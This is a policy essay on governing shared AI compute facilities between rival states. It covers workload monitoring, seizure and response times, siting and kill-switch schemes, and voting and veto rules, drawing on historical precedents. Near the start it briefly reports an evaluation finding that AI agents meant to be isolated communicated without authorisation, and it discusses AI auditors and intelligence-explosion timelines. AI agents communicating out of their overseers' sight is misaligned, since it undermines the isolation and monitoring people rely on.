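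Automation also makes the work harder to follow. At 2,000 tokens per chip per second, a rate that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses for a large inference cluster, the hall would produce 200 million tokens a second. Reading them as they were produced would take roughly 40 million people working without a break. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other communicated without authorisation.

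At such speeds, software has to do most of the monitoring, and some of that software may be AI. Baker and colleagues suggest AI auditors that could adapt their tests as they went along, though they consider it unclear when AI agents will be reliable enough. The operators could wipe the auditors' memory afterwards to protect secrets. Both states would also have to trust the auditing model, and neither is likely to accept one that only its rival has examined.

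People are better suited to guarding things that change slowly, such as doors, cables and machines, and to deciding what to do after an alarm. If the chips keep running while a two-state team spends an hour investigating, the hall can perform about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than MIRI's ceiling for post-training. Under a limit that strict, an alarm would have to stop the affected chips automatically and leave the staff to decide whether to restart them. Every false alarm would then interrupt legitimate work until the staff of both states agreed on the restart.

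## Where the facility stands and who can disable or seize it

Resident staff can raise an alarm if the host tries to seize a facility, but they can't hold the building against soldiers. The outcome then depends on how quickly the other members can disable the chips and how long the host needs to benefit from them. The facility's location affects both times because it determines whose police can enter, whose power lines supply the site and whose aircraft can arrive first.

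### The seizure condition

A seizure is pointless if the other members can disable the chips before the seizer gains a lasting advantage. They have to notice it, decide what to do and then do it, so the condition is:

time to detect + time to decide + time to disable < time the seizer needs

The seizer's time includes breaking the locks as well as the computing that follows.

The times in this example are invented, and the chips run at the speed assumed earlier. Suppose that foreign staff report a seizure, or fall silent, within one hour. Their governments take 48 hours to decide, and disabling the chips takes another six, for a total of 55 hours. The seizer breaks the locks in 24 hours, perhaps through a flaw in software that all the chips share.

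| What the seizer does with the chips | Time it needs, including the locks | Is a 55-hour response fast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model with 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s | About 290 days | Yes |
| Does the same on a million H100s | About 30 days | Yes |
| Completes the last 5% of that run on a million H100s | About 59 hours | Barely |
| Automates AI research with the chips of 2033 | About 16 days | Yes |
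| Automates AI research with the chips of 2040 | About 39 hours | No |

A state that wanted to seize a facility would do best to wait until a large joint training run was almost finished. If it only wanted a finished model stored in the building, it might be able to take it within minutes, before any other government could respond.

The last two rows adapt Forethought's calculation about Plan A. It concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and each advance speeds up the next. If this would take a year with the chips of 2030, it might take two weeks with those of 2033 and about 15 hours with those of 2040. These are worst cases, since they assume the seizer has a large share of the world's chips. A commenter on Forethought's article also objects that some research steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result, take a fixed time however many chips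 are available.

Deciding what to do takes up the largest part of the response time and is the hardest part to predict. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a worrying discovery in 2031, and the dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain until China agrees to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, points out that radar can show whether a rival has launched nuclear missiles, while the evidence of a dangerous AI project would be the opinion of experts who often disagree. The evidence of an armed seizure is much closer to the radar case, so a seizure is easier to respond to than a disguised workload.

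A host can also take a facility by legal means, which may look much less like an attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that governments may be able to lawfully compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate. If a court in the host state ordered the operator to keep foreign staff out of one hall during a fraud investigation, the other members might spend a week arguing whether this was a seizure. They could avoid that argument by agreeing beforehand that any loss of access longer than a few hours counts as a seizure.

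### One site, several sites, or an exchange

A single site in a neutral country keeps both rivals' police and courts away from the building. Using one site is also the cheapest to guard and makes it easy for the chips to work together. But whoever seizes the site gets all the chips, and a small neutral state could not stop a great power from flying in troops. The rival with the nearer air base would have an advantage, so the site would have to be about equally far from both rivals' nearest bases. The host would probably have less use for the chips than either rival because it has no frontier developers, though it could offer to sell them to one side.

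Spreading the chips among the members reduces what any one of them can seize, which is why the Acheson-Lilienthal Report recommended it for atomic plants. If ten countries each host 100,000 H100s, a host that seizes its own hall would need 290 days for the run in the table instead of 30. The other hosts could also seize theirs, so at worst the pool might break up into national shares.

The sizes of those shares matter more than the number of sites. Under Intelsat for AGI, the United States could seize the half of the chips on its soil at once, while the other founders would have to combine their shares to match it. Using many sites also costs more, because each needs its own guards, locks and inspectors, and the slower links between sites make joint training harder.

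In an exchange, each state keeps its own chips but puts them where its rival can destroy them. This protects against the owner using the chips to break the agreement. But it also makes theft by the rival more likely, because a state that can destroy a nearby data centre may be able to capture it instead. The owner therefore needs a way to destroy the chips before the rival's soldiers reach them.

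### Plan A's data centres in Mongolia and Canada

Plan A's exchange builds on licensed, mutually audited data centres, which Astral Codex Ten calls "whitesites". Auditors in chip factories would also check that new chips go to these sites. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop.

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explains that the United States would build its data centres in Mongolia after the agreement, and China would build its own in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each country could annex the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects that the people inside would destroy their own chips first, so neither country would end up with them. The planners call this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. The encrypted "continue" messages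 described earlier would be a second safeguard.

Kokotajlo recommends using both methods because people doubted each one. Some told the planners that American politicians would never accept data centres in Mongolia, while others thought politicians would distrust a technical switch that someone might hack.

The facilities would be placed abroad so that destroying them is less likely to start a war. Many American data centres are in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, and a Chinese missile strike there could easily start a world war. Destroying the same number of chips in an empty part of Mongolia would kill far fewer people and would not hit American territory. Kokotajlo still calls this a very scary situation that could end in war. He wants the loss to be serious enough that a government would destroy the chips only to stop something worse, not over a tariff dispute. This assumes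 that a government would be willing to destroy them at all.

According to Forethought, each country would keep a stock of chips in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach and equal to what it had before the agreement. In 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%, but 80% of the stored chips would be American and 8% Chinese. If each side destroyed the other's new data centres, the American advantage would grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1, so the exchange would hurt China more.

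The geography suits the plan in one respect, because the United States and China would each struggle to defend a site beside the other. Mongolia borders only China and Russia, so the United States could not send troops or spare parts there without crossing the territory or airspace of one of them. China would find it just as hard to defend a site in Canada, which borders the United States.

The two hosts are in different positions, however. Canada is a military ally of the United States, while Mongolia is not an ally of China and has spent decades seeking other partners to balance China and Russia. But China buys most of Mongolia's exports, which gives it economic influence there.

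Electricity would give China even more influence. At the power use assumed earlier, two million H100s, about a tenth of the world's frontier chips, would need about 2.5 gigawatts before cooling. That is probably more than all of Mongolia's power stations can produce today. The Oyu Tolgoi copper mine, one of the country's largest industrial sites, has relied on electricity from China. If an American data centre in Mongolia did the same, China could cut its power without any special treaty provision.

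### Defended sites and disarmed switches

Forethought worries that a state planning to break the agreement would prepare for the response. It could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its own chips, get ready to disrupt the rival's military operations, and fly in troops to defend the data centres. The troops would need to hold the data centres for only a few days, or less if the state already had 2040-era chips. Forethought therefore suggests that the United States should have no military presence in or near the country that hosts its data centres, and that the same rule should apply to everyone else.

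A rule that broad would require the United States to give up much more than China. American bases in South Korea are about 2,000 kilometres from Mongolia's capital, less than three hours away by transport aircraft if China let them through, while China has no bases near Canada. A ban on troops and air defences only at the sites themselves would be much easier to accept, but it would delay a prepared defender only for the time it takes to fly them in.

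Troops can stop soldiers who come to annex a data centre, but they need air defences to stop a missile. If the rival is willing to use missiles, the rule should concentrate on air defences, which are large and fairly easy for inspectors to spot.

The exchange becomes harder to arrange when a third power reaches the AI frontier. In Forethought's example, Europe would presumably put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then have to rely on China to destroy the data centres near China, but China and Europe might instead use them together against the United States. The three powers could choose sites that all of them could reach, but few places are near all three and far from everyone's cities.

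Exposed data centres could also make a crisis worse. Friedman argues that they could invite a surprise attack, a seizure, or hasty destruction after a false alarm. A state that expects to lose its data centres soon has a reason to use them while it still can. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on weapons that can survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, but Plan A deliberately leaves the data centres vulnerable to one.

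A government might also destroy its rival's chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, describes a scenario in which China decides that its economy depends less on AI than the American one does. China could then gain a relative advantage by triggering the destruction of both sides' data centres. Earlier in the discussion, one of the planners responded to a separate complaint, that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes, by arguing that even a loosely structured agreement would be better than the present situation. That may be true for someone who expects disaster without an agreement, but a government that doubts the danger would mainly see a new threat to its economy.

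### Slowing the seizer and speeding up the response

Members can change the times in the seizure condition by how they build a facility. The most obvious method is to have a party other than the host control its electricity and cooling. Brookings points out that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling systems, transformers or generators. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East and interrupted their power supply, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. A neighbouring member that supplied a facility's electricity could stop the chips by cutting the power, without a military strike.

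A power cut gives the other members time but doesn't permanently disable the chips. Gas turbines that fit on lorry trailers can produce about 30 megawatts each, so five or six could run a hall of 100,000 H100s and its cooling. A host with these turbines nearby might restart the chips within days. A site with a million chips would need more than 50 turbines, which would be much harder to collect in secret. Splitting the power supply therefore protects large sites better than small ones, provided the members ban big generators on site. Brookings reports that US developers, by contrast, are rapidly building power plants beside their data centres to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

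Members could also divide up the supply of spare parts. At the failure rate given earlier, a hall of 12,500 servers has 48 hardware failures a day. If every failure permanently stopped one server, half the servers would be out of action after six months, and the hall would wear out just before it reached 10^27 FLOP. In practice, engineers would restart some machines and repair others with parts from broken ones. Withholding parts is a useful defence against a host that needs most of a year to reach that total, but a host with a million chips that needed a month would lose only about 5% of its computing.

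Whoever seized the facility might try to move the chips somewhere safer. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100s are portable enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3, a far larger chip, is much harder to steal. The servers in the example would weigh about 1,600 tonnes and fill some 80 lorries. Satellites could easily spot a convoy that large on the only road out of a desert, but following it through the suburbs of a large city would be much harder.

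Distance from cities also makes it easier to decide on a strike, because fewer people would die. Fewer outsiders would notice a quiet takeover of an isolated site, so the members would need a reliable way to communicate with their staff. A remote site would not slow ordinary use much, because data takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back. Brookings observes that training depends far less on location than serving customers does.

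The main drawback of a remote site is the added cost. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5% of its value. If the cost grew in proportion, a gigawatt site that waited a year for a power line across a desert could lose over $5 billion. Canada would be a sensible host on these grounds. Carnegie ranks the United States near the top for speed and cost, but a one-year delay would put it behind Canada, the United Arab Emirates, Finland and India.

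The quickest response is to ruin the chips on command, using devices built into the racks. If a member's staff could set them off, the 55 hours in the example might shrink to one. But a frightened technician could then destroy billions of dollars' worth of equipment by mistake, and any member could threaten to destroy it. It would be safer for the staff to cut the power at once, which is easy to reverse, and destroy the chips only if the host started to restore the power without permission. This would leave the governments a few days to talk, as long as the host could not restore the power sooner.

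### The space station, Kaesong and Eurodif

The International Space Station is the best-known example of rivals dividing up essential equipment. Russian modules and cargo ships carry most of the engines that keep the station in orbit, while American solar panels produce most of its electricity. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the head of its space agency publicly asked who would stop the station from falling if the United States ended cooperation. Russia later said it would leave after 2024, then agreed to stay until 2028. The partners kept working together through the worst period in their relations since the Cold War.

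However, the United States also worked to reduce its dependence on Russia. An American Cygnus cargo ship raised the International Space Station's orbit in 2022, and SpaceX's Dragon did so in 2024. Members of a joint computing facility would have the same reason to develop substitutes for whatever their rivals supplied, so every few years they would have to review who supplies which parts. The station is also a poor test of the risk of seizure, because neither country could gain much by taking it, while a state that seized a hall full of chips could gain a great deal.

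Kaesong is a closer match, because a hostile host took over a shared site. The industrial complex opened in 2004 in North Korea, about ten kilometres from the border. South Korea provided the companies, machinery and electricity, and North Korea provided the land and more than 50,000 workers. In 2013, the North withdrew its workers for about five months. In February 2016, after a North Korean nuclear test and rocket launch, the South announced that it was closing the complex. The next day the North expelled the remaining South Koreans, froze the companies' assets and put the site under military control. The South cut off the electricity that night.

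The response was quick, but it did not get the machinery back. By 2023, the South Korean government was accusing the North of running some of the factories without permission. AI chips need far more electricity than sewing machines, so a power cut would do more to hinder a state that seized a data centre. But the delay would be useful only if the other members used it to negotiate or to destroy the chips. The North also seized the Kaesong factories after the South had decided to leave. A joint facility would need a plan for an angry withdrawal as well as for a planned attack, since a host may take whatever its departing partner leaves behind.

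France withheld enriched uranium from Iran in the Eurodif dispute without seizing anything. Eurodif was a French-led consortium that built a uranium enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France. In 1975, Iran acquired an indirect 10% stake, which entitled it to a share of the enriched uranium, and lent the project $1 billion. After the 1979 revolution, the new Iranian government stopped its payments and cancelled its orders. It later demanded its share of the uranium, but France refused. A 1991 settlement returned the loan with interest, but Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

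The case shows that a share in a plant is worth little when the plant stands on another state's territory and the shareholder cannot shut it down. It was not simple theft by the host, since both governments had broken with the original bargain. Iran eventually got its money back, but a refund would not restore the lead lost by a state shut out of a joint AI facility for twelve years. Iranian officials later used the episode to argue that their country had to enrich uranium at home, and a state with a similar grievance over AI might start building its own data centres.

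### What the host wants

Each of these arrangements also needs a host country, which will have its own views about foreign data centres and soldiers on its territory. Friedman complains that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. He argues that host governments would bargain over sovereignty, security guarantees, access to technology and a share of the profits.

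Voters in the host countries might reject the plan. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by Zvi, quotes Kyle Corbitt, who finds the technical side of the scenario more or less plausible but cannot imagine Canadians letting China build thousands of data centres, especially if they learned that the planners had chosen Canada as "a soft target for the US". Zvi does not consider this one of the harder problems as long as the economics work out. But money may not be enough, because the plan requires Canada to accept that American forces might one day take over sites on its soil, and in 2025 President Trump repeatedly said that Canada should become the 51st US state. Mongolia would have to accept the same risk from China, whose last imperial dynasty ruled it until 1911.

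If Canada refuses, Kokotajlo would look for another country. He expects several to volunteer, because data centres would give them influence over a technology they might otherwise have no part in. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he suggests that Mongolia could demand to see what the data centres were doing, and perhaps own some of them. He accepts that the host could destroy the chips, which he calls a huge concession.

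A host country that wanted both rivals to keep the agreement, and depended on neither, could hold a third key and cut the power if one of them cheated. But it could also threaten to cut the power to get a better trade deal. Brookings warns that such leverage over the United States would be hard to undo once American companies had spent billions of dollars on sites abroad.

The host would probably also ask for air defences before accepting the facility, because Iranian strikes in March hit data centres in countries that were hosting an American company. According to Brookings, Iranian state media said the one in Bahrain was a target because it supported US military and intelligence operations. The new facility would be much larger and more important. Plan A would rule out air defences, however, because any that could protect the facility from a third country's drones might also stop the rival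 from destroying it.

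## Voting and veto rules for approving workloads

Most disputes at a joint facility would be about what to run on the chips, not who holds the building. The locks described earlier open when *k* of *n* key holders sign, and the voting rule sets *k*. Members must also decide what happens to the chips when they can't agree, and that decision may matter more than the choice of *k*.

### Five kinds of decision

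Members would first decide which classes of workload to admit. A class might be "inference with models that all members have tested" or "training medical models with less than 10^25 FLOP". Hundreds of workloads in an admitted class could then run without another vote, so defining a class too loosely could do more damage than approving one harmful workload.

Approving a single run is a narrower decision. For Run A, the 15-day medical run described earlier, engineers from the member states would only have to check that it belonged to an admitted class. If it didn't, it would need its own vote. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a similar division of work for a laboratory run by European countries and close partners. Two independent expert boards, one of them concerned with scaling and deployment, would advise the member countries, which would keep ultimate control.

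The rules should require few votes to stop a training run but many to release its results. A mistaken stop usually delays training by a few days, because engineers save copies of the weights as they go and can resume from the latest one. A mistaken release is harder to undo, because nobody can reliably recall a model once copies have left the facility.

No state should be able to change the rules alone, because it would then control every other decision. But the members must have some way to change them, because fixed rules go out of date. Suppose that every year, better algorithms triple what each operation achieves. After two years, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would allow a run as powerful as one that needed 9 × 10^25 FLOP when the members set the limit. To prevent this, the limit could fall automatically each year unless the members agreed to keep it.

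### What each voting rule costs

Unanimity requires every member to agree. A simple majority is more than half the votes, and a qualified majority is some higher share, such as two-thirds. Under weighted voting, some members have more votes than others, usually because they pay more or use more. A double majority must meet two separate thresholds. In the Council of the European Union, for example, most laws need the support of at least 55% of the member states, and those states must contain at least 65% of the EU's population.

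Suppose each member approves a harmless run with probability 0.9, and the members decide independently. If all three members must agree, they approve the run 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If two of the three are enough, this rises to 97%. With five members who must all agree, it falls to 59%. A project that needed ten separate approvals from all three members would get all ten only 4% of the time.

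Requiring unanimity works much better than requiring two of three votes when a run is dangerous. Suppose each member independently has a 70% chance of recognising the danger and voting no. Under unanimity, a dangerous run goes ahead only if all three members miss the danger, which happens about 3% of the time. If two votes are enough, it goes ahead whenever at least two members miss the danger, which happens about 22% of the time.

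Real members would not decide independently, because allies share intelligence and rivals may oppose each other regardless of a workload's merits. Suppose the members are two rivals and a neutral state, and the rivals disagree about every important run. A unanimity rule would block every such run, while a two-of-three rule would let the neutral state decide each one by siding with one rival against the other.

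Two-of-three approval technically meets the test for a joint facility, since no state can run a workload alone, but it lets the neutral and one rival approve a run that the other rival considers a threat. The neutral would also come under heavy pressure, and a small country that sold most of its exports to one rival might find it hard to vote against that rival. To bind the rivals to each other, the rule has to require both of their votes. The neutral could still help, for example by judging whether a run matched what had been approved.

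The United States and China would find it just as hard to agree on weighted votes. The United States would have about 83% of the two countries' combined votes if votes followed the shares of AI compute given earlier, and China would have about 80% if they followed population. Either formula would let one country decide every simple-majority vote.

A qualified majority requirement can also give one member an implicit veto. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) gives the example of the International Monetary Fund, which needs 85% of the votes to change its members' quotas. The United States is the only country with more than 15%, so only it can block a change by itself.

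The overview is an informal review that relied partly on conversations with language models, but it also reports figures from a published dataset of international organisations founded after 1944. About 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. Security organisations were more likely than others to require unanimity, which fits the arithmetic above, because states will accept a much higher risk of being outvoted on postal standards than on their own defence.

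ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, has rival states on its council. According to Forethought, the European Union has 45.6% of the votes, while China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States have 9.1% each. But the budget, new members and changes to the agreement all require unanimity, so vote shares don't matter on the questions members care about most.

### What happens when nobody agrees

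The central choice is what the chips do by default when members deadlock. Suppose states A and B each have a veto, and A wants to continue a run that B wants to end. If the run needs continuing consent from both states, B can end it by doing nothing. But if an approved run continues until both states agree to stop it, B cannot end it without A's agreement.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how a default can reverse the effect of a veto. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, but they would return 30 days after a party to the deal reported a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could normally have vetoed sanctions, but under this rule a veto could only help bring them back. Britain, France and Germany reported a breach in August 2025, the vote to keep the sanctions lifted failed, and the sanctions returned in September.

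Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions, so the default changed the legal position but not their behaviour. A joint facility could enforce its default physically, by using chips that need a new licence every few hours and stop if nobody issues one, even if a government objects to the procedure.

A default of "no run" favours restraint, but it may also favour whichever state is ahead, because a deadlock freezes the states' relative positions. If the United States' existing models were already better than China's, it could comfortably refuse new runs for longer than China could. The default might therefore be harder to negotiate than the number of votes.

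If approved runs continue during a deadlock, whoever sets the agenda has the advantage. A state could propose a vaguely described run when its partners badly wanted something else approved, then block every later attempt to stop the run. Its partners would have to foresee everything that might go wrong before they voted.

Some agreements might require majority approval to start a run but let any single member halt it without a vote. This comes close to requiring unanimity, since a member that loses the vote can stop the run as soon as it starts. But the objector has to act openly and take the blame, which may discourage trivial objections and may also discourage a small state from challenging a powerful ally.

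Frequent mistakes would make this right disruptive. If each of five members had a 0.1% chance of stopping a run by mistake on any given day, a 90-day run would have a 36% chance of at least one interruption. Voting before each stop would prevent some of these mistakes, but a hall of 100,000 H100s could perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP during a two-day vote. Stopping the chips immediately and debating the decision afterwards would be safer.

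The members would then need a rule for restarting. If a stop expired after two weeks unless another member supported it, a single objector could delay a run but not prevent it. That may be enough for an ally worried about a technical fault, but a rival that feared the run itself would need a stop that lasted until it withdrew its objection.

One workable set of rules for two rivals and several smaller members would be:

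| Decision | Votes needed | If the members don't agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Admit a class of workloads** | Both rivals and a majority of the others | The class stays closed |
| **Approve one run** | A technical check by both rivals if an admitted class covers it; otherwise, the same votes as for a new class | The run doesn't start |
| **Stop a run** | Either rival for as long as it wishes, or any other member for two weeks | The chips stay off until the stop expires or the state that ordered it withdraws it |
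| **Release results** | All members | The results stay inside |
| **Change the rules** | All members | The old rules remain, with compute limits that fall each year |

Members would approve far fewer workloads under these rules than under a simple majority. The rules suit a facility meant to restrain rivals, but would frustrate members who mainly wanted to share a supercomputer.

### Delay, unrelated bargains and split projects

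A two-week review would nearly double the time that run A takes. Research would be delayed more, because each experiment often depends on the result of the last. Reviews would add 20 weeks to a series of ten such experiments. Approving whole classes of work avoids most of this delay, but reviewers then look less closely at each run.

Another remedy is a deadline for objections. NATO often uses a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless a member objects in time. A joint facility could approve routine workloads this way. But a member with few experts might miss a dangerous proposal among hundreds of harmless ones, so silence should not count as consent to a large training run.

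Members could also trade their votes for unrelated concessions. NATO needs the consent of every member to admit a new one, and Turkey held up Sweden's application for about 20 months. Turkey's president openly linked the application to the purchase of F-16 fighter aircraft from the United States. The Turkish parliament approved the application in January 2024, and within days the United States approved the $23 billion sale.

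Bargains like this can make agreement possible when a member would otherwise have nothing to gain, but they are more troubling when the veto exists for safety. A state might drop its objection to a run it considers dangerous in return for lower tariffs, which would not make the run any safer. It might also object to a run it considers safe in the hope of winning concessions.

The members could require technical reasons for every objection and have experts from several countries examine them. This would embarrass a state that used a weak excuse, but it would not stop a great power from finding a better one. The experts also could not safely overrule a rival that really feared the workload.

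Voting rules that treat large runs more strictly than small ones also encourage applicants to split their projects. If runs below 10^24 FLOP needed only a technical check, a state could submit a thousand of them and reach 10^27 without a vote. Counting the total compute behind each model, as the locks could do, would catch a state that passed the weights from one run to the next, but not one that ran hundreds of separate small experiments to find a better training method. To prevent that, the members would also need to limit each state's total compute over a year.

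Honest applicants, by contrast, will want one approval for the whole project if each vote might fail, and may bundle a doubtful experiment with a popular one on cancer. The members could approve a project's total budget at the start and vote again at set points. Stopping a project would become harder as spending accumulated, since few governments would want to cancel a run that was 90% complete.

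### The quarrel over the veto in 1946

The best-known veto dispute over a shared technology was about punishing violations rather than approving work. When Bernard Baruch presented his revision of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, he insisted that no state should be able to veto its own punishment for breaking the agreement. Substantive action by the 11-member Security Council then required seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. The Soviet Union had far fewer friends on the Council than the United States, so without its veto it could expect to be outvoted.

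Acheson thought Baruch's demand to abolish the veto added nothing useful and would make Soviet agreement less likely. If a great power broke the treaty, other states would have to decide whether to fight it, and that decision would be no easier without the veto.

The two sides were closer on daily operations. In December 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the Security Council veto would not apply to the work of the control commissions, so no government could use it to obstruct an inspection. They still disagreed about punishment, and at the end of the month the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American position by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Its report then went to the Security Council, where in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's work.

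A joint facility could avoid part of this dispute. On the Security Council, a veto protected a violator by blocking punishment. If a facility's chips stop without continuing consent, a member can end a great power's violation by withholding a key, without having to win a vote. But this works only for violations inside the facility. If a member were caught with a secret data centre elsewhere, the others would have to decide on a punishment, and would face the same veto problem as in 1946.

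### Allied votes at Intelsat and Urenco

Intelsat, the model for one of the proposals compared earlier, gave its strongest member a majority of votes but left that member's allies some power. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the rules. Under the interim agreements of 1964, each member's share of the vote depended on its estimated use, measured by telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1%, and its share could never fall below 50.5%.

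However, 14 kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for matters such as the budget, contracts and launches. The Europeans could therefore delay those decisions but not block them.

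A veto that expires suits a commercial satellite project, where delays cost money. It would be a poor safeguard against a dangerous training run, because the state that wanted the run would only have to wait. Forethought also notes that Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. The voting rules may still have mattered, since members who knew who would win a vote could bargain accordingly.

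The United States later accepted a smaller vote under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973 and capped its share at 40% however much it used the system. According to Forethought, all sides had expected the American technical lead to shrink, and the United States was willing to give up later influence for a quick start and control over the early choices. Allies in an AI project would find the same trade less attractive, because a larger vote nine years later might be worth very little if the early choices included building the first superintelligence.

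Intelsat's permanent treaty, in the text published by the United Nations, used different voting rules for different bodies. Each state had one vote in the Assembly of Parties, which needed a two-thirds majority on substantive matters. On the Board of Governors, votes depended on use of the system. If the members did not unanimously agree that Intelsat should finance separate satellites for specialised services, those that wanted the satellites could pay for and own them. This was a sensible way to settle a commercial disagreement, but a similar clause would defeat the purpose of a joint AI facility, because a state could use its own chips for a run the others had refused.

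Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" would also give the United States a majority, with 52% of the votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members, but the draft treaty attached to the proposal includes only the vote requirement. Companies could buy up to 23% of the equity but would have no vote. If they bought the full 23% and those shares were excluded from the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone under the draft treaty. With the founders' condition, it would still need the agreement of five of the other eight founders.

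The draft's major decisions include choosing the developer, deploying a model, releasing its weights and enforcing the agreement, but not starting a training run. The United States could therefore start one with its own votes, subject to a scaling policy that needs a two-thirds majority. The other founders would have to rely on that policy and on their access to the kill switches.

Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, separates business decisions from political ones. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set it up under the Treaty of Almelo in 1970. A committee of the three governments supervises it and decides unanimously on questions such as security, safeguards against military use and the export of technology, but leaves the daily running of the plants to the company. A joint AI facility could similarly let professional managers schedule approved work while governments decided which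 classes of workload to admit and what could leave the facility.

In the late 1970s, Dutch politicians held up a contract to supply enriched uranium to Brazil because they wanted stricter controls on the plutonium that Brazilian reactors would produce. Britain and West Germany wanted the deal, and the Dutch government eventually gave way. The veto gave the Netherlands time to draw attention to a real safety concern, but it did not let the country resist its partners indefinitely. The three countries were allies, and none feared that another would use the plants to defeat it in a war.

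### A strong executive and a minority pause

The IOCCR, which would pool most of the world's frontier compute, would borrow its structure from the European Coal and Steel Community. Six countries founded the Community in 1951, six years after some of them had been at war with each other. Its executive, the High Authority, had nine members who were supposed to act independently of their governments. The High Authority could make many decisions by majority vote, but needed a Council of Ministers to approve some of the most important ones. A parliamentary assembly could dismiss the High Authority.

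The IOCCR's executive could quickly bring chips together and organise safety research. More severe penalties would need more votes, so restricting a member's access to the best models would take fewer votes than reducing its compute.

The European precedent is less encouraging for an executive that confronts large members. In 1959, with unsold coal piling up, the High Authority asked the Council to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have let the Authority set production quotas. The Council refused, with France and West Germany among the opponents. If those governments would not let a common body limit coal production, the United States and China would be at least as reluctant to let one limit their AI.

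The most original part of the IOCCR's design is that a minority of members can pause computing even if the executive disagrees. The proposal suggests a threshold of about 30% of members, or three states in an organisation of ten. This makes it difficult for a majority to protect a dangerous project, while preventing any single state from shutting down everyone's chips out of spite.

Neither the United States nor China could order a pause without two partners. If either failed to find them, its remaining option under the proposal would be to attack the facility, for instance with missiles. A rival that loses a vote needs an option short of war, and a continue key of its own would provide one. The proposal also allows a threshold above 50%, in which case a minority could no longer order a pause. The threshold would determine whether the IOCCR served mainly to restrain its members or to let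 most of them overrule the rest.

### Plan A's missing procedure

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from July 2026, argues that the AI Futures Project has described only half a deal. Its Plan A explains at length how the United States and China would watch each other's chips and be able to destroy them, but barely covers how the two governments would decide what those chips may do.

In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Plan A, the agreement would start with the United States and China and eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. In the scenario, these countries end up banning the training methods that most of them consider unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power. According to the critique, this is a contest of strength with better information. An agreement normally narrows what the parties can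 bargain over, and states might hesitate to sign one that didn't.

The critique offers the World Trade Organization as a contrast, because its members settle disputes by a fixed procedure. Under the WTO's unusually strong default, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But appointing the judges who hear appeals requires consensus. The United States began blocking new appointments in 2017, and by the end of 2020 no judges were left. A state that loses a case can now file an appeal that there are no judges to hear. The members of a joint facility would have to prevent anyone from disabling its rules in the same way. They could, for example, keep reviewers in office until their successors arrive.

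A tiebreaker would be harder still to arrange. With only two members, nobody can break a tie, and according to the critique, neither country is likely to give others the deciding vote. China in particular would object to a group of democracies that could outvote it.

One of the plan's co-authors replied in the same thread that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea. The co-author argued that even without one, open research and mutual deterrence would improve on the status quo. The critic answered that the lack of structure would put governments off, because they would be accepting a definite danger to reduce a vague one.

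The author's reply is fair but incomplete, since two rivals can benefit from an agreement that never mentions voting. The Soviet Union and the United States discussed complaints under their 1972 missile defence treaty in a joint commission that took no votes. But this process could be very slow. The United States began complaining about a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet Union admitted only in 1989 that it had broken the treaty. AI developers might go through several generations of models in that time.

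With only two members, a voting rule can do little more than require both to agree. Plan A needs a deadline and a default. In its 2031 example, Chinese regulators consider a new training method safe and American regulators don't. Because each government regulates its own companies, a Chinese company can use the method unless the United States makes a convincing threat. If new methods stayed banned until both governments approved them, China would have to persuade the United States instead. Each government would have to accept that default without knowing which country would make the next discovery.

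## Model weights and know-how that leave the facility

The facility's keys and voting rules apply only to its own chips. A state that gets a copy of a trained model out of the building can run it at home without its partners' consent, and they may never find out. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing the stockpile, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

### How few chips a copy needs

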